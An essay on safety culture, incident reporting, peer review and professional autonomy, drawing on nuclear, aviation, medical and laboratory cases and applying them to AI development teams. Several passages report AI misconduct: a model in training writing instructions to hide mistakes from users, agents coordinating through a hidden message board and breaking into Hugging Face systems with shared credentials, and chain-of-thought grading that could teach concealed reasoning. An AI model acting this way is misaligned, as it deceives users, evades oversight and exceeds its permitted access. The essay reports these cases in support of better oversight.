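# Safety culture, incident sharing and peer review in AI development teams

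## What do safety culture, peer review and professional autonomy mean?

Safety culture is the shared values and habits that determine how much weight an organisation gives to safety when it conflicts with other aims. Nuclear experts brought the term into use after the 1986 Chernobyl accident, and safety researchers have since applied it to airlines, hospitals and, more recently, companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI). These companies depend on researchers and engineers who expect to choose their own methods and judge their own work. These employees give up some of that freedom when they follow safety routines, report incidents or have colleagues review their work.

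Suppose a researcher at an AI company is reading the logs of a training run. The model summarises its work as it goes, and in one summary she finds an instruction to hide a mistake from the user. The run is on schedule and no customer has used the model. She could assume the instruction is a quirk and carry on, mention it to a colleague, or report it to someone with the power to stop the run. OpenAI found something very similar on 9 July 2026. According to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*, several copies of a model in training for the GPT-5.6 series had written instructions in their summaries to hide mistakes or misbehaviour from the user. OpenAI made the case public on 16 September, when it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six such reports.

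The researcher found an incident, meaning an event in which a system or person acts outside what the people in charge intended or allowed, whether or not harm follows. It is also a misalignment incident, because an AI model acted against the intentions or instructions of its developers or users. OpenAI's definition, as reported in Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, is about as broad: behaviour that does not fit a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints.

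A near miss is an incident that could have caused harm but did not. Doctors distinguish it from an adverse event, in which the patient is harmed, and they treat the two differently in practice. In *Barriers to Incident Reporting by Physicians* (2024), Anderson, Stephens and colleagues sent a survey to 116 surgeons and trainee surgeons at one American hospital. Of the 38 who answered the question about near misses, 25 said that staff reported them never, rarely or only sometimes.

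A near miss can be an early warning. In May 2026, AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own) in OpenAI's training runs began leaving notes for one another in a shared store of software packages, which nobody had planned. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, an internal team noticed this in late May, but the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about the agents' message board in early July. Between 11 and 13 July, agents that shared tools and login credentials on a rebuilt board broke into parts of the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

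Silence also changes what people regard as normal. If the researcher lets the odd summary pass and nothing bad follows, she and her colleagues will find the next one easier to dismiss. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in her study of the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, called this gradual acceptance of departures from safety standards the normalisation of deviance. Arguing mainly by comparison with earlier disasters, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) claim in *Unsafe at any AUC* that the preconditions of such disasters, including constant rush and a dislike of bad news, are common in information technology.

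### Who develops a model, and in what stages

At an AI company, researchers develop training methods and run experiments. Engineers build and maintain the software and the computer clusters that run the models. Safety staff study how models fail, test them for dangerous abilities and design safeguards. Product staff turn a model into a service and are responsible for launch dates and customers. These roles overlap, and someone who finds a problem in a log may have to report it to another group to reach a person who can act on it.

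In training, a program first adjusts a model's internal numbers until the model predicts an enormous body of text well. Later rounds shape its behaviour with human feedback and automatic scores for success at tasks. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, explains that each added layer makes it harder to tell why the model behaves as it does. Developers shape the conditions of training but do not program every behaviour, as an engineer would in ordinary software, so odd behaviour is hard to interpret. The researcher has no drawing of the model to check, as a plant engineer has for a stuck valve, so she has to judge for herself whether the line in the summary means anything.

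In evaluation, staff measure what a model can do and work out which safeguards it will need. They often run these tests in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and switch some safeguards off so that the results show the model's full ability. Deployment is the release of the model to users, and staff continue to monitor it afterwards. Harm can occur well before deployment. The agents' notes appeared during training, and the break-in at Hugging Face happened during an evaluation, carried out mostly by a prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release. People who think of their work as research were in effect operating a hazardous system.

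### Safety culture and safety climate

The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), which advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), introduced the term "safety culture" in its 1986 report on Chernobyl. It returned to the idea in 1988 but left the meaning open. INSAG tried to define the term in its fourth report, IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), usually cited as INSAG-4, and admitted there that it had found no consensus to build on. The report defines safety culture as the "assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" that makes nuclear plant safety an overriding priority, so that safety issues get "the attention warranted by their significance".

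That wording covers organisations as well as individuals, so careful staff under a reckless management would not meet it. It also requires attention in proportion to the significance of the issue, so a researcher can still conclude, with good reason, that a quirk is not a safety issue. The IAEA has since widened the definition beyond power stations. The 2016 version, reproduced in ICRPaedia's *Safety culture* (2019), replaces "nuclear plant safety" with "protection and safety".

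INSAG divided safety culture into a framework that managers must provide (policy, resources, clear responsibilities, rewards) and the response of staff to it. It wanted staff to have a questioning attitude, take a rigorous and prudent approach, and communicate. They should stop and think when a problem arises, forgo shortcuts and document unusual results. Following good practices mechanically was not enough. INSAG expected every organisation to reply that "this is what we do already", so it added pages of questions for organisations to use in examining themselves. Those for research organisations include whether researchers identify the limitations of their results, whether they can report new information that may invalidate an earlier safety analysis, and where they can appeal if the first notification has no effect. An AI company could use these questions almost unchanged, since one odd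 summary may undermine an earlier finding that a model was safe.

In *Engineering a Safety Culture*, the psychologist James Reason (1997) criticised INSAG's definition for setting an ideal without offering a means of reaching it. He preferred a 1993 definition from Britain's Health and Safety Commission, which treats safety culture as the product of the values, attitudes, skills and patterns of behaviour that determine how committed to safety an organisation is, and how good at it. The definition is still disputed, and *Issues and complexities in safety culture assessment in healthcare*, a 2023 review, counts more than 51 distinct versions.

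Managers and consultants tend to treat culture as something an organisation has, which new measures can change, while many academics treat it as something an organisation is, which grows out of the beliefs of all its members. Reason sides with the managers. He follows the anthropologist Geert Hofstede, who held that deliberately changing adults' values is nearly impossible, but that management can influence shared practices through structures and systems. If Hofstede is right, an AI company can start with a reporting form and a review meeting without first changing its researchers' values, though the researchers may not fill in the form if the academics are right.

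Reason's own account starts from a shortage of evidence. Serious accidents are rare, so a quiet year tells managers little about how close they came to one. They need other data, from incidents, near misses and regular checks on the system. Where the people who manage and operate the system have such knowledge and keep it current, Reason speaks of an informed culture, which for his purposes is the same thing as a safety culture. He builds it from four parts:

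- A reporting culture is one in which people are prepared to report their own errors and near misses.
- A just culture makes such reports possible. It is a rule for responding to error that protects honest mistakes and punishes only reckless or deliberate violations. Reason rejects a general amnesty, which in his view staff would not find credible.
- A flexible culture lets control pass, when events move fast, from the person with the highest rank to the person with the most relevant skill, and back again afterwards.
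- A learning culture is the will and the competence to draw the right conclusions from the reports and to make major reforms where they are needed. Reason considered it probably the easiest part to design and the hardest to make work.

In practice, the researcher with the odd summary needs somewhere to send a report. She needs to know that she won't lose her job if the cause turns out to be an honest mistake in her own training set-up. Somebody has to listen when she advises a pause, even if she is junior to the people who want the run finished. She is also less likely to report again if she sees no result from her report. Reason ranks only a lack of trust as a greater deterrent.

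People confuse psychological safety with just culture, a closely related idea. Psychological safety is a team's shared belief that nobody will punish or ridicule a member for speaking up, whereas a just culture is a rule of the organisation. A company can publish a fair rule and still have teams that do not believe in it. The blameless postmortem, common in software companies, is narrower than either. It is a written review of a failure that looks for causes in the system and does not assign personal fault. It need not be the amnesty that Reason rejects, since a company can deal with recklessness separately.

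How much culture affects safety is harder to establish. Reason opens with evidence from airlines worldwide. In 1995, the risk to passengers ranged from 1 in 11 million on the best carriers to 1 in 260,000 on the worst, a 42-fold difference, although airlines fly much the same aircraft and train their crews to similar standards. Reason attributes most of the gap to safety culture, but the figures do not measure any airline's culture, and he grants that national and company resources also play a part.

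Attempts to measure safety culture usually measure safety climate instead, which is what staff say about safety priorities at a given time. Payne, Bergman and colleagues (2018) distinguish the two by method, with observation and interviews used to study culture and questionnaires used to study climate. *The Safety Attitudes Questionnaire*, a 2006 paper on a survey for hospital staff, explains that a survey captures perceptions but generally cannot capture the behaviour, values and competencies that also belong to culture. Many authors still use the terms interchangeably, so a published "safety culture score" is often a climate score. Everyone at the researcher's company could agree on a form that safety comes first, while her own team habitually finishes the run before asking questions.

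### Peer review of papers and of conduct

Peer review is the examination of a person's or team's work by others with the same expertise. Researchers know it best as refereeing, in which specialists read a manuscript and judge whether the evidence supports the claims. The author decides what to submit and when, and the usual penalty for a poor result is rejection. Peer review of conduct examines how a colleague or team worked, including work they would rather not have shown. INSAG wanted both kinds of review. It asked research organisations whether they published regularly in refereed journals, and nuclear plants whether staff took part in peer reviews of safety activities to reduce human error.

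The same incident can call for both refereeing and a review of conduct. OpenAI discovered that in some training runs, the programs that score a model's work had access to its chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers. A model trained this way might learn to write reasoning that earns a good score and conceals misbehaviour. OpenAI published an analysis of the damage, and Redwood Research, an outside safety group, mostly agreed with it in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. Weighing the evidence that the chain of thought was still useful for monitoring is refereeing. Finding out how the programs got access to the text, and who should have noticed, is a review of conduct, which requires access to people and records that a published analysis does not provide.

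Reason wanted peers to help judge conduct after accidents. A "jury" of people from the same line of work would say whether a well-motivated and equally competent colleague might have made the same error. Such a verdict has little force if nobody can act on it. Group accountability means that a team or profession answers for the conduct of its members and can correct them, so colleagues have to do more than give an opinion.

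Managers can also examine incidents. *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*, in The Indian Express, describes OpenAI's framework of September 2026, under which researchers report misalignment incidents to senior safety and alignment leaders, who decide whether to investigate further. Those leaders may well have the expertise of peers, but they also have authority over the outcome. An embedded assessor, an outside evaluator with working access inside an AI company, would see more than a referee and be less beholden to management. The case for such access is that outsiders otherwise miss incidents. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list by the evaluation organisation METR, relies mostly on public reporting, and METR cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies did not report or did not catch.

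### Three kinds of professional autonomy

Professional autonomy is the freedom of skilled workers to choose their tasks and methods and to answer only to their peers for the results. A worker can have one part of this freedom without the others. A researcher has autonomy over topics if she decides what to work on, for example whether to study deception in models or cheaper ways to train them. She has autonomy over methods if she decides which tools to use, which checks to run and when to stop. She has autonomy over judgement if only fellow specialists may decide whether her work was good.

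Shared safety routines limit autonomy over methods. INSAG's test for plant staff was whether they followed procedures strictly "even when quicker methods are available". Review limits autonomy over judgement, especially when it is done by outsiders, and INSAG wanted regular review by competent people outside the normal chain of command. Staff can still have autonomy over topics under both. A company can require the same checks before every large training run without telling anyone what to study, although halting a line of research would limit that freedom too.

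Routines and reviews are likely to meet different objections. An engineer may complain that a checklist is slow or does not fit the experiment, and a trial can partly settle that. People who object to a review more often doubt that the reviewer knows enough, or worry that the findings will be used to punish them. INSAG seems to have expected this, as it advised organisations to promote reviews as a help to the people under review and to avoid any appearance of "a punitive search for shortcomings".

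Safety also depends on the judgement that these rules restrict. No procedure can list everything that a new model might do, and Reason's flexible culture relies on the specialist on the spot. He quotes field researchers who studied high-reliability organisations, which run hazardous operations for long periods with far fewer serious accidents than expected. In air traffic control and on an aircraft carrier, they found that people monitored one another without a damaging loss of autonomy or trust. But those crews could rely on tested procedures for almost every routine task and had trained in them for a long time. AI developers have much less guidance. OpenAI said in September 2026, as quoted by The Indian Express, that the industry had no common framework with explicit standards even for disclosing misalignment. A colleague who reviewed the researcher's decision to let the odd summary pass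 would first have to work out what she should have done.

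## Why do autonomous professionals resist shared safety rules?

Doctors have long maintained that only another doctor can say what a colleague should have done, and the American sociologist Eliot Freidson put that claim at the centre of his account of the professions. In *Profession of Medicine* (1970), he argued that a profession differs from other occupations because its members have won the right to control their own work. They decide how to do it, and only they may judge whether a colleague has done it well. They defend this right on the grounds that outsiders lack the necessary knowledge, and promise in return to correct colleagues who fall short. Freidson doubted this promise, and when he studied a group practice for *Doctoring Together* (1975), he found its doctors reluctant to criticise one another. In *Professionalism: The Third Logic* (2001), however, he defended professional control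 as an alternative to control by customers or managers.

If Freidson is right, professionals will object to a safety rule even when it takes none of their time, because it hands one of their decisions to someone else. British doctors gained the right to regulate themselves under the Medical Act of 1858. In *The Moment of Patient Safety*, a history of harm to patients in Britain's National Health Service (NHS), Sirrs (2024) treats the Act as a bargain in which the profession controlled who could join it and implicitly promised safe and effective treatment in return. Doctors kept this autonomy when the NHS began in 1948.

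### Five barriers to very safe work

Amalberti, Auroy and colleagues (2005), in *Five System Barriers to Achieving Ultrasafe Health Care*, asked why hospitals that borrow safety tools from aviation and nuclear power do not become equally safe. They found that most industries have similar tools. The safest ones differ in their willingness to abandon traditions of autonomy that workers believe they need. To reach this conclusion, they ranked industries by their rate of catastrophes per exposure, for example per flight or per anaesthetic. They then looked for features present in all work up to a certain level of safety and absent from all safer work. They called these features barriers, and described five:

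1. Performance has no limit. Where people pursue a goal whatever it takes, the risk of a fatal event approaches 1 in 100 per exposure. Mountaineers who have climbed more than three Himalayan peaks of 8,000 metres run a risk of death above 1 in 30. These climbers are experts, and the most audacious experts take the greatest risks. Safer industries forbid some undertakings even to people with the skill to attempt them.
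2. Individuals pursue their own goals. Drivers on a busy road get in one another's way, and safety requires each of them to give something up. Nuclear plant operators lost some autonomy after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, and airline pilots lost some authority when airlines began to train crews as teams.
3. Workers see themselves as craftsmen. To become safer still, they have to turn into "equivalent actors", so alike in skill and method that it does not matter which of them does the job.
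4. Professionals protect themselves. As accidents become rare, the public tolerates them less. Staff who fear blame then impose rules that clear them of responsibility and burden their colleagues, so senior leaders have to decide what is best for the whole system.
5. Rules pile up. European aviation regulators were adding more than 200 policies, guidance documents and rules a year although safety had stopped improving, and they never withdrew the old ones. Pilots broke more rules as a result. Amalberti and colleagues advised hospitals in this position to remove useless rules and give clinicians more latitude.

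Amalberti and colleagues expected professionals to find it very difficult to change from craftsmen to "equivalent actors", who are interchangeable with their peers. Airline passengers don't know or care who is flying the plane, and patients feel much the same about anaesthetists, but many choose their surgeon by name. The researchers put the risk of death from anaesthesia at close to 1 in a million for healthy patients, and the comparable risk in surgery nearer to 1 in 10,000.

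This hundredfold gap is weak evidence that interchangeable staff make work safer. The anaesthesia figure covers only healthy patients, while the surgical figure has no such restriction. The paper acknowledges that the quality of its statistics varies, and it relies on the ranking of industries more than on exact values. Stable work might also explain both the interchangeable staff and the better safety record, since it is easier to standardise and probably safer to begin with. The paper itself suggests this when it says that interchangeable staff need stable conditions, which are common in radiology and pharmacy but rare in emergency surgery.

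They therefore proposed two tiers of medicine. In blood transfusion and low-risk anaesthesia, staff would follow procedure, accept outside supervision and aim for a risk below 1 in 100,000. Surgical wards and intensive care units would operate as high-reliability organisations, where staff would defer to individual experts, monitor one another and aim for a risk below 1 in 10,000.

On this reading, autonomy over topics is hazardous when nothing limits ambition, so surgeons and mountaineers have to give up the freedom to attempt certain things. Autonomy over methods is hazardous in stable work but often necessary in unstable work. AI developers would probably belong in the second tier because their systems change within months, though they may not have got past the mountaineers' stage.

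### Doctors and the right to judge their own errors

Amalberti and colleagues compared whole industries, so they could not show how individual professionals think about rules. Danielsson, Nilsen and colleagues interviewed 28 doctors at two Swedish hospitals between 2013 and 2015 for *The professional culture among physicians in Sweden* (2018). They held 16 interviews, six of them with groups. Eleven doctors were interns, eleven were residents (doctors training in a specialty) and six were consultants, the most senior grade.

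The doctors felt that the profession expected them to make no mistakes, and they knew this discouraged them from talking about the ones they made. One resident described feeling ashamed of an error and trying to ignore it before filing a report. The doctors also wanted to decide for themselves which events to report and when, even if this departed from the guidelines. Many doubted that reporting served any purpose except to find someone to blame. They were sceptical of management decisions in general, and wanted rational arguments before committing to anything other than patient care.

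Independence was hardest on the least experienced doctors. Asking for help conflicted with the image of a decisive, self-reliant doctor, and one resident thought junior staff made wrong decisions because they kept calls to the consultant to a minimum. Danielsson and colleagues interviewed volunteers recruited through hospital managers and did not measure harm to patients. Their study is good evidence of what these doctors believed, but weaker evidence of what those beliefs led to.

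Sociologist Justin Waring interviewed 28 specialist doctors about incident reporting for *Beyond Blame* (2005), a two-year case study in the UK. Fear of blame deterred them from reporting, but they also had other reasons. Many thought reporting was pointless because they regarded errors as an inevitable part of medicine. They also disliked the paperwork and worried that managers would use the reports to regulate medical work. A promise not to punish anyone would address only the fear of blame.

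The British dispute over audit, the systematic evaluation of the quality of care, also centred on managers. The government formalised doctors' participation in 1989, and the medical Royal Colleges promoted it. But Sirrs writes that many clinicians resisted audit because they saw it as a managerial attack on their autonomy, and that in 1992 many doctors still thought only professionals should investigate medical accidents. Sirrs draws on official papers, medical journals, newspapers and earlier research, which can document the objections but not how many doctors shared them.

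Doctors did enforce their own standards. Sirrs cites the sociologist Charles Bosk, who observed surgeons at an elite American teaching hospital. The surgeons forgave a colleague's errors of technique or judgement if they were not repeated, but fiercely reprimanded lapses such as bad timekeeping, which they regarded as moral failings. A surgeon could therefore be strict about conduct and still see no need for an outsider to count errors.

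More children died after heart surgery at the Bristol Royal Infirmary than at other specialist units. The hospital's chief executive told the public inquiry that only clinicians could identify defects in other clinicians' performance. Managers saw their own role as providing the facilities, and left criticism to the doctors. But the General Medical Council (GMC), the profession's regulator, warned doctors in its guidance that disparaging a colleague's skill could amount to serious professional misconduct. The damage came from leaving doctors to judge one another's performance. Others could have compared the surgeons' death rates with those of other hospitals without dictating how they operated.

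### Lead scientists and their laboratories

University laboratories resemble AI research groups more closely than hospitals do, because much of the work is new. A principal investigator, who obtains the money and directs the research, runs each laboratory group. On 7 January 2010, a graduate student at Texas Tech University lost three fingers in an explosion that also burned his hands and face and injured one of his eyes. The US Chemical Safety Board's October 2011 case study, *Texas Tech University Laboratory Explosion*, reconstructs the accident mainly from interviews, because the students' notebooks had no dates and often left out quantities.

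The group made small amounts of explosive compounds for a project on detecting them. Its two principal investigators had set a limit of 100 milligrams but had told only some students, and only verbally. None of the students the board interviewed knew of a strict limit, and they thought 200 to 300 milligrams was about right. The injured student and a first-year colleague made roughly 10 grams, a hundred times the limit, so that a single batch would cover all their tests. They did not ask first, and no rule required them to. The injured student had taken off his goggles when he went back to stir the powder one more time.

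The university already had safety inspectors, who frequently found violations in the chemistry department's 118 laboratories but could not close any of them. The inspectors belonged to the facilities office and did not report directly to anyone who could compel a scientist to act. Some principal investigators thought the inspectors were "building a case" against them when they reported violations to the head of department, and also said they could not "babysit" their students. The Chemical Safety Board compared the department to a set of fiefdoms, whose heads do much as they please as long as they keep out of one another's territory.

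These fiefdoms did not share news of accidents either. About three years earlier, another student had confused units of measurement and made 30 grams of an explosive. The principal investigator learned of this at a group meeting, in front of the student who later lost his fingers, and immediately divided the material into safer quantities. Nobody reported the near miss outside the research groups.

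Autonomy over topics contributed little to this accident, because the group could have studied explosives more safely. Autonomy over methods was dangerous because it had passed by default to students, who had no training in explosives and had to decide for themselves when to ask for advice. Autonomy over judgement added to the danger because scientists who regarded an inspection as an intrusion had no reason to learn from its findings.

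Inspectors are in a weak position because a university is in effect two organisations. The Art & State of Safety Journal Club's *Constructing Consequences for non-compliance* (2021) describes a collegial side, which governs itself by consensus, and a bureaucracy with a chain of command. Safety staff usually belong to the bureaucracy, while scientists look to their colleagues. Huising and Silbey's *Governing the gap* (2011) examines how safety staff can get anything done in these circumstances, using fieldwork from 2001 to 2007 at "Eastern University", an American research university with more than 500 laboratories. A team of observers attended meetings, worked in laboratories, interviewed people and followed more than 30 practical questions about safety and environmental rules until somebody settled them.

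Federal inspectors recorded more than 3,000 violations at Eastern in 1999. Both sides regarded all of them as minor except one, which was that nobody could say who was responsible for what. The university agreed to build a new safety system, made the scientists responsible for following the rules and appointed coordinators in the departments to help them. The coordinators inspected laboratories, but had to persuade researchers to change their habits. *Producing Professional Authority through Scut Work* (2015), which draws on Freidson, distinguishes formal authority, the right to give orders, from manifest authority, the ability to obtain obedience in a particular situation. The coordinators had little formal authority. They gained manifest authority by answering scientists' questions, and lost face whenever they could not.

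The coordinators had heard conflicting advice about what researchers could pour down the sink, so they compared notes every week and asked anyone who might know, including scientists, building staff and one coordinator's spouse. They found that one old building had once treated its own waste water, so scientists there could safely pour away more than scientists elsewhere. When these scientists moved to other buildings, they kept the habit and taught it to their students. Nobody had noticed that the habit was wrong for those buildings, because each laboratory knew only the reasons for its own practices.

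The coordinators then had stickers put above laboratory sinks across the university, listing 11 categories of substances that could go down the drain. The list reflected both the coordinators' and the scientists' views. For some laboratories it was stricter than the law required, and the coordinators planned to adjust it with the scientists where local equipment allowed. The university's own safety specialists objected that no single rule could suit every laboratory. They were used to running their own affairs, and some intended to ignore the new system until it went away. Safety specialists can evidently protect their discretion as much as the people they advise do.

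Huising and Silbey describe the result as close to compliant. They studied a single, well-funded university whose leaders were committed to the system, and did not measure whether accidents fell. They were more concerned with the limits of persuasion in a later paper, *Constructing Consequences for Non-Compliance in Academic Laboratories* (2013), where they found that the university shielded faculty members from the consequences of breaking rules, which made it hard to hold anyone to account.

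### The case for autonomy

The sink sticker shows the benefit of a common rule, but rules are always incomplete, and following one strictly is safe only if its author foresaw the situation. Huising and Silbey argue that organisations routinely succeed because workers, instead of following the prescribed procedure, interpret rules, find workarounds and invent many of the routines the organisation comes to depend on. At Eastern, a coordinator wanted to know how many feet of a corridor had to be clear for people to escape a fire. The safety specialist could not give a number, because the answer depended on the corridor, the building and the activities inside it. A single figure would have been easy to enforce but wrong in many places.

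Safety rules can also increase one risk while reducing another. After hospitals infected many French patients with HIV through transfusions in the 1980s, the authorities added dozens of controls. Transfusion became much safer, but donors grew scarce and doctors used less blood. Amalberti and colleagues report that severe anaemia returned after having almost disappeared. People who write rules against infection are focused on a different risk from the one a doctor sees in a patient who needs blood.

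Autonomy matters most when the organisation itself is the source of danger. In the French case, the relevant medical authorities recommended testing donated blood immediately, but public health officials delayed it. Many people believed they did so to save money and avoid buying an American test. At Bristol, an anaesthetist, Steve Bolsin, raised the alarm about the children's deaths. A worker who defines good work as whatever the employer has approved has no grounds for such an objection. Interchangeable staff also have less bargaining power, because if one person refuses a job, a manager can give it to another. A specialist who is hard to replace, and who answers to a profession as well as an employer, is better placed to refuse an unsafe order.

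Nurses had little autonomy over judgement for much of the twentieth century, and patients were no safer for it. Professional codes required nurses to defer to doctors, and they risked disciplinary action if they raised concerns outside approved channels. More supervision did not solve the problem either. The British government set up several agencies to monitor hospitals after 2000, but all of them failed to act on warning signs at the Mid Staffordshire hospital trust, where a public inquiry in 2013 exposed abuse and neglect of patients. Sirrs quotes the inquiry's chairman, who described a culture of "doing the system's business".

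The Bristol case strongly supports letting individuals judge and object, but it gives much weaker support to letting a profession keep others from examining its work. People can cite it for either side because both freedoms fall under autonomy over judgement. Bolsin needed the freedom to criticise other doctors, and the profession's freedom from outside scrutiny made his criticism necessary and risky. An organisation that wants dissent therefore has to protect dissenters from colleagues as well as managers. Sirrs notes that many doctors who spoke up faced victimisation or dismissal.

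Autonomy over methods can also protect people, as long as the person exercising it understands the hazard. After the Texas Tech explosion, an outside board of explosives experts recommended that all laboratories in the programme make no more than 500 milligrams at a time. The board followed US Navy guidelines, which said an explosion of that size could injure someone but not permanently. The Texas Tech principal investigators found this risk unacceptable and set their own limit at 50 milligrams. Requiring them to keep to the common limit would have left their students less safe, so shared rules work best here as a minimum standard that experts may make stricter.

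Some rules make it easier for professionals to refuse their employers. Airlines keep a list of the minimum equipment an aircraft needs before it can fly, and even skilled pilots must follow it. The list restricts how pilots work, but they can also cite it when the airline wants a flight to leave on time. Similarly, an AI researcher could more easily stop a training run if a written rule already covered her reason.

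### When professionals accept limits

Doctors and scientists accepted some restrictions, and were more willing to do so when people who knew the work had helped write them. The principal investigators who had resented inspections at Texas Tech imposed a stricter limit on themselves than the experts had asked for. Scientists at Eastern contributed to the list above their sinks. British doctors had supported a national enquiry into maternal deaths since 1952, decades before the quarrel over audit. Fellow professionals reviewed the cases, and the doctors trusted that the enquiry would keep them confidential. But their cooperation depended on the enquiry having little power. Participation was voluntary, and nobody had to carry out the recommendations.

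Professionals also resist rules when they can't see the reason for them. One Swedish consultant in the study by Danielsson and colleagues said that doctors resist procedures and checklists that come without context. The consultant made an exception for the checklist used before operations, because it was short and its benefit was easy to understand. An accident makes the reason for a rule obvious. Before the explosion, Texas Tech's researchers needed a committee's approval for work with human subjects, laboratory animals or recombinant DNA, but not for making explosives. Afterwards, the university added explosives to the committee's remit.

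Respected local leaders probably help, but there is less evidence for this. Junior doctors in Sweden said that it felt good to hear experienced colleagues talk about their own mistakes, and one resident considered their immediate manager's attitude a key factor. At Texas Tech, principal investigators set a bad example. They decided for themselves when to wear protective equipment, and their students did the same, some of them relying on ordinary glasses. None of this research compared groups whose respected leader adopted a rule with similar groups that had no such leader.

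Pressure from outside came before most of these changes. Huising and Silbey list it among the conditions the coordinators needed, along with unscheduled working time and managers who did not dictate the details. Eastern University had no spills or toxic emissions on record and had left its specialists to manage themselves for fifty years, until federal inspectors arrived. At Texas Tech, the funding agency began to require written procedures and outside review only after the explosion. In the NHS, rising legal claims led to a scheme from the mid-1990s that offered hospitals cheaper cover if they improved their reporting systems. Professionals had a large say in the new rules, but they rarely started the process.

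## What do high-reliability organisations do, and can others copy them?

The idea that a surgical ward could operate as a high-reliability organisation comes from research that began at the University of California, Berkeley, in the mid-1980s. While other researchers were explaining how organisations had caused disasters, Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin looked for organisations that could easily have had a disaster but had not. They chose the US Navy's nuclear aircraft carriers, the federal air traffic control system and Pacific Gas and Electric, which runs the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California. Roberts, in *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, recalls that formal interviews and questionnaires were of little use, because both require the researcher to know roughly what is going on already. The team therefore relied on intensive case studies and spent a lot of time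 watching people work.

### On the flight deck

*The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes operations on the aircraft carriers Carl Vinson and Enterprise, which the researchers followed through training and across the Pacific. The crews landed aircraft on a short, moving runway, surrounded by fuel and live weapons. Many of the sailors were about 20 years old. Almost the entire crew changed every forty months, and half the officers left each year.

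An aircraft carrier has a steep formal hierarchy, but during flight operations people of different ranks dealt with one another more like colleagues. Events on deck moved too fast for anyone to consult a superior. Even the most junior sailor on deck had a duty to suspend flights immediately if he saw danger. His superiors might later review or criticise his judgement, but they would not penalise him for being wrong, and often congratulated him publicly if he was right.

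All three organisations had what Reason called a flexible culture. According to Roberts, experts of any rank made the decisions in emergencies and very busy periods. Managers monitored these decisions and stepped in only when they saw something about to go wrong.

The crews also checked one another constantly. A landing aircraft catches a cable on the deck, and four engines below must each be set for its weight and speed. A setting that is too heavy can tear the hook off the aircraft, and one that is too light can let it roll into the sea. Two separate stations repeated the settings, and up to a dozen people around the ship might be listening. By April 1987, Enterprise had completed 250,000 of these landings, with about a million settings, and had no recorded setting error that led to the loss of an aircraft. Experienced crew members thought the whole fleet had made six or seven such errors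 in twenty years, and Rochlin and colleagues used this to estimate a rate of about one in a million. But the Navy did not document wrong settings that somebody caught in time, so nobody could tell how often the cross-checks had prevented an accident.

Air traffic controllers achieved their record differently. They stayed in their jobs longer and used fixed rules, such as five miles between aircraft, to keep a wide safety margin. The Navy had to work much closer to the limit with inexperienced people. Rochlin and colleagues came to believe its high turnover helped, because it forced the ship to train people constantly. New officers questioned established habits and veteran sailors defended them, so even standard procedures received regular scrutiny.

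This training took weeks at sea before each deployment. When the Navy cut one carrier's preparation by two weeks to save money, the crew had to finish training in the middle of a difficult exercise, and the researchers saw higher risks to people and equipment. They warned that the Navy was a "can-do" organisation, reluctant to admit until very late that it was not ready.

### The five principles

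Karl Weick, an organisational psychologist who had joined the Berkeley group, later worked with Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld on what people in these organisations do from moment to moment. In 1999 they described five processes, which *Managing the Unexpected* (Weick and Sutcliffe, 2007) presents as principles for any organisation. The first three help people notice trouble, and the other two help them contain it.

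- **Preoccupation with failure.** People treat a small lapse as a sign that something may be wrong with the whole system. Psych Safety's *Organizing for High Reliability*, a summary of the 1999 paper, mentions a sailor who reported a lost tool. His report grounded all the aircraft, and he received a commendation for it.
- **Reluctance to simplify.** People seek out different views of a situation before they decide what it is. On the carriers, officers from many units argued over the next day's flights. Each resisted demands that would compromise the safety of his own unit, and they went to a superior only when they were deadlocked.
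- **Sensitivity to operations.** People pay attention to what is happening now, whatever the plan was. Experienced crew did not follow every word of the radio chatter during a landing, but reacted almost instantly to anything that did not fit the usual pattern.
- **Commitment to resilience.** People prepare to recover from surprises that they failed to prevent. Most officers on the carriers knew several jobs besides their own and could take them over in an emergency.
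- **Deference to expertise.** Decisions go to the person who knows most about the problem. Officers new to a carrier had to learn the details of their work from senior enlisted specialists, whom they outranked.

Weick and Sutcliffe use a forest fire to illustrate the danger of simplifying. On 4 May 2000, a crew in New Mexico began a controlled burn of 300 acres to clear hazardous fuel. The man in charge had rated the burn's difficulty using a scale of 1 to 3 that someone had mistakenly posted online, but the correct scale ran to 5. His scores suggested low to moderate complexity, while the same judgements on the correct scale would have suggested moderate to high. He was not qualified to direct a high-complexity burn, which would also have required more people. Three days later the wind rose, and the fire eventually covered 48,000 acres, burned down 235 homes and caused $1 billion of damage.

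He had followed the scale correctly, but it was the wrong scale, and nobody at five federal agencies had noticed. A company that reduces a model's dangerous abilities to a score runs a similar risk. But Weick and Sutcliffe already knew how the fire had ended when they looked for its causes. If the wind had stayed low, the wrong scale might have looked like a clerical slip, and few people would have studied the crew.

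### Do these practices make an organisation safe?

The Berkeley researchers had the opposite problem, because they studied organisations that had succeeded. Roberts concedes that most research in the field still "selects on the dependent variable", meaning that researchers identify organisations they think are reliable and then describe what these have in common. Accident-prone organisations may do many of the same things, so researchers would have to compare the two groups to learn which practices prevent accidents.

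Roberts tells an old, probably invented, story about an artillery crew on the eve of the Second World War. Whenever the gun fired, one man stood to the side with his arm out and his fist clenched. Nobody knew why until a veteran of the previous war explained that the man was holding the horses. The Berkeley team knew little about the history of the organisations it studied, and Roberts thinks they too probably kept practices that no longer served a purpose. Anyone who copies an aircraft carrier may therefore copy some of those practices as well.

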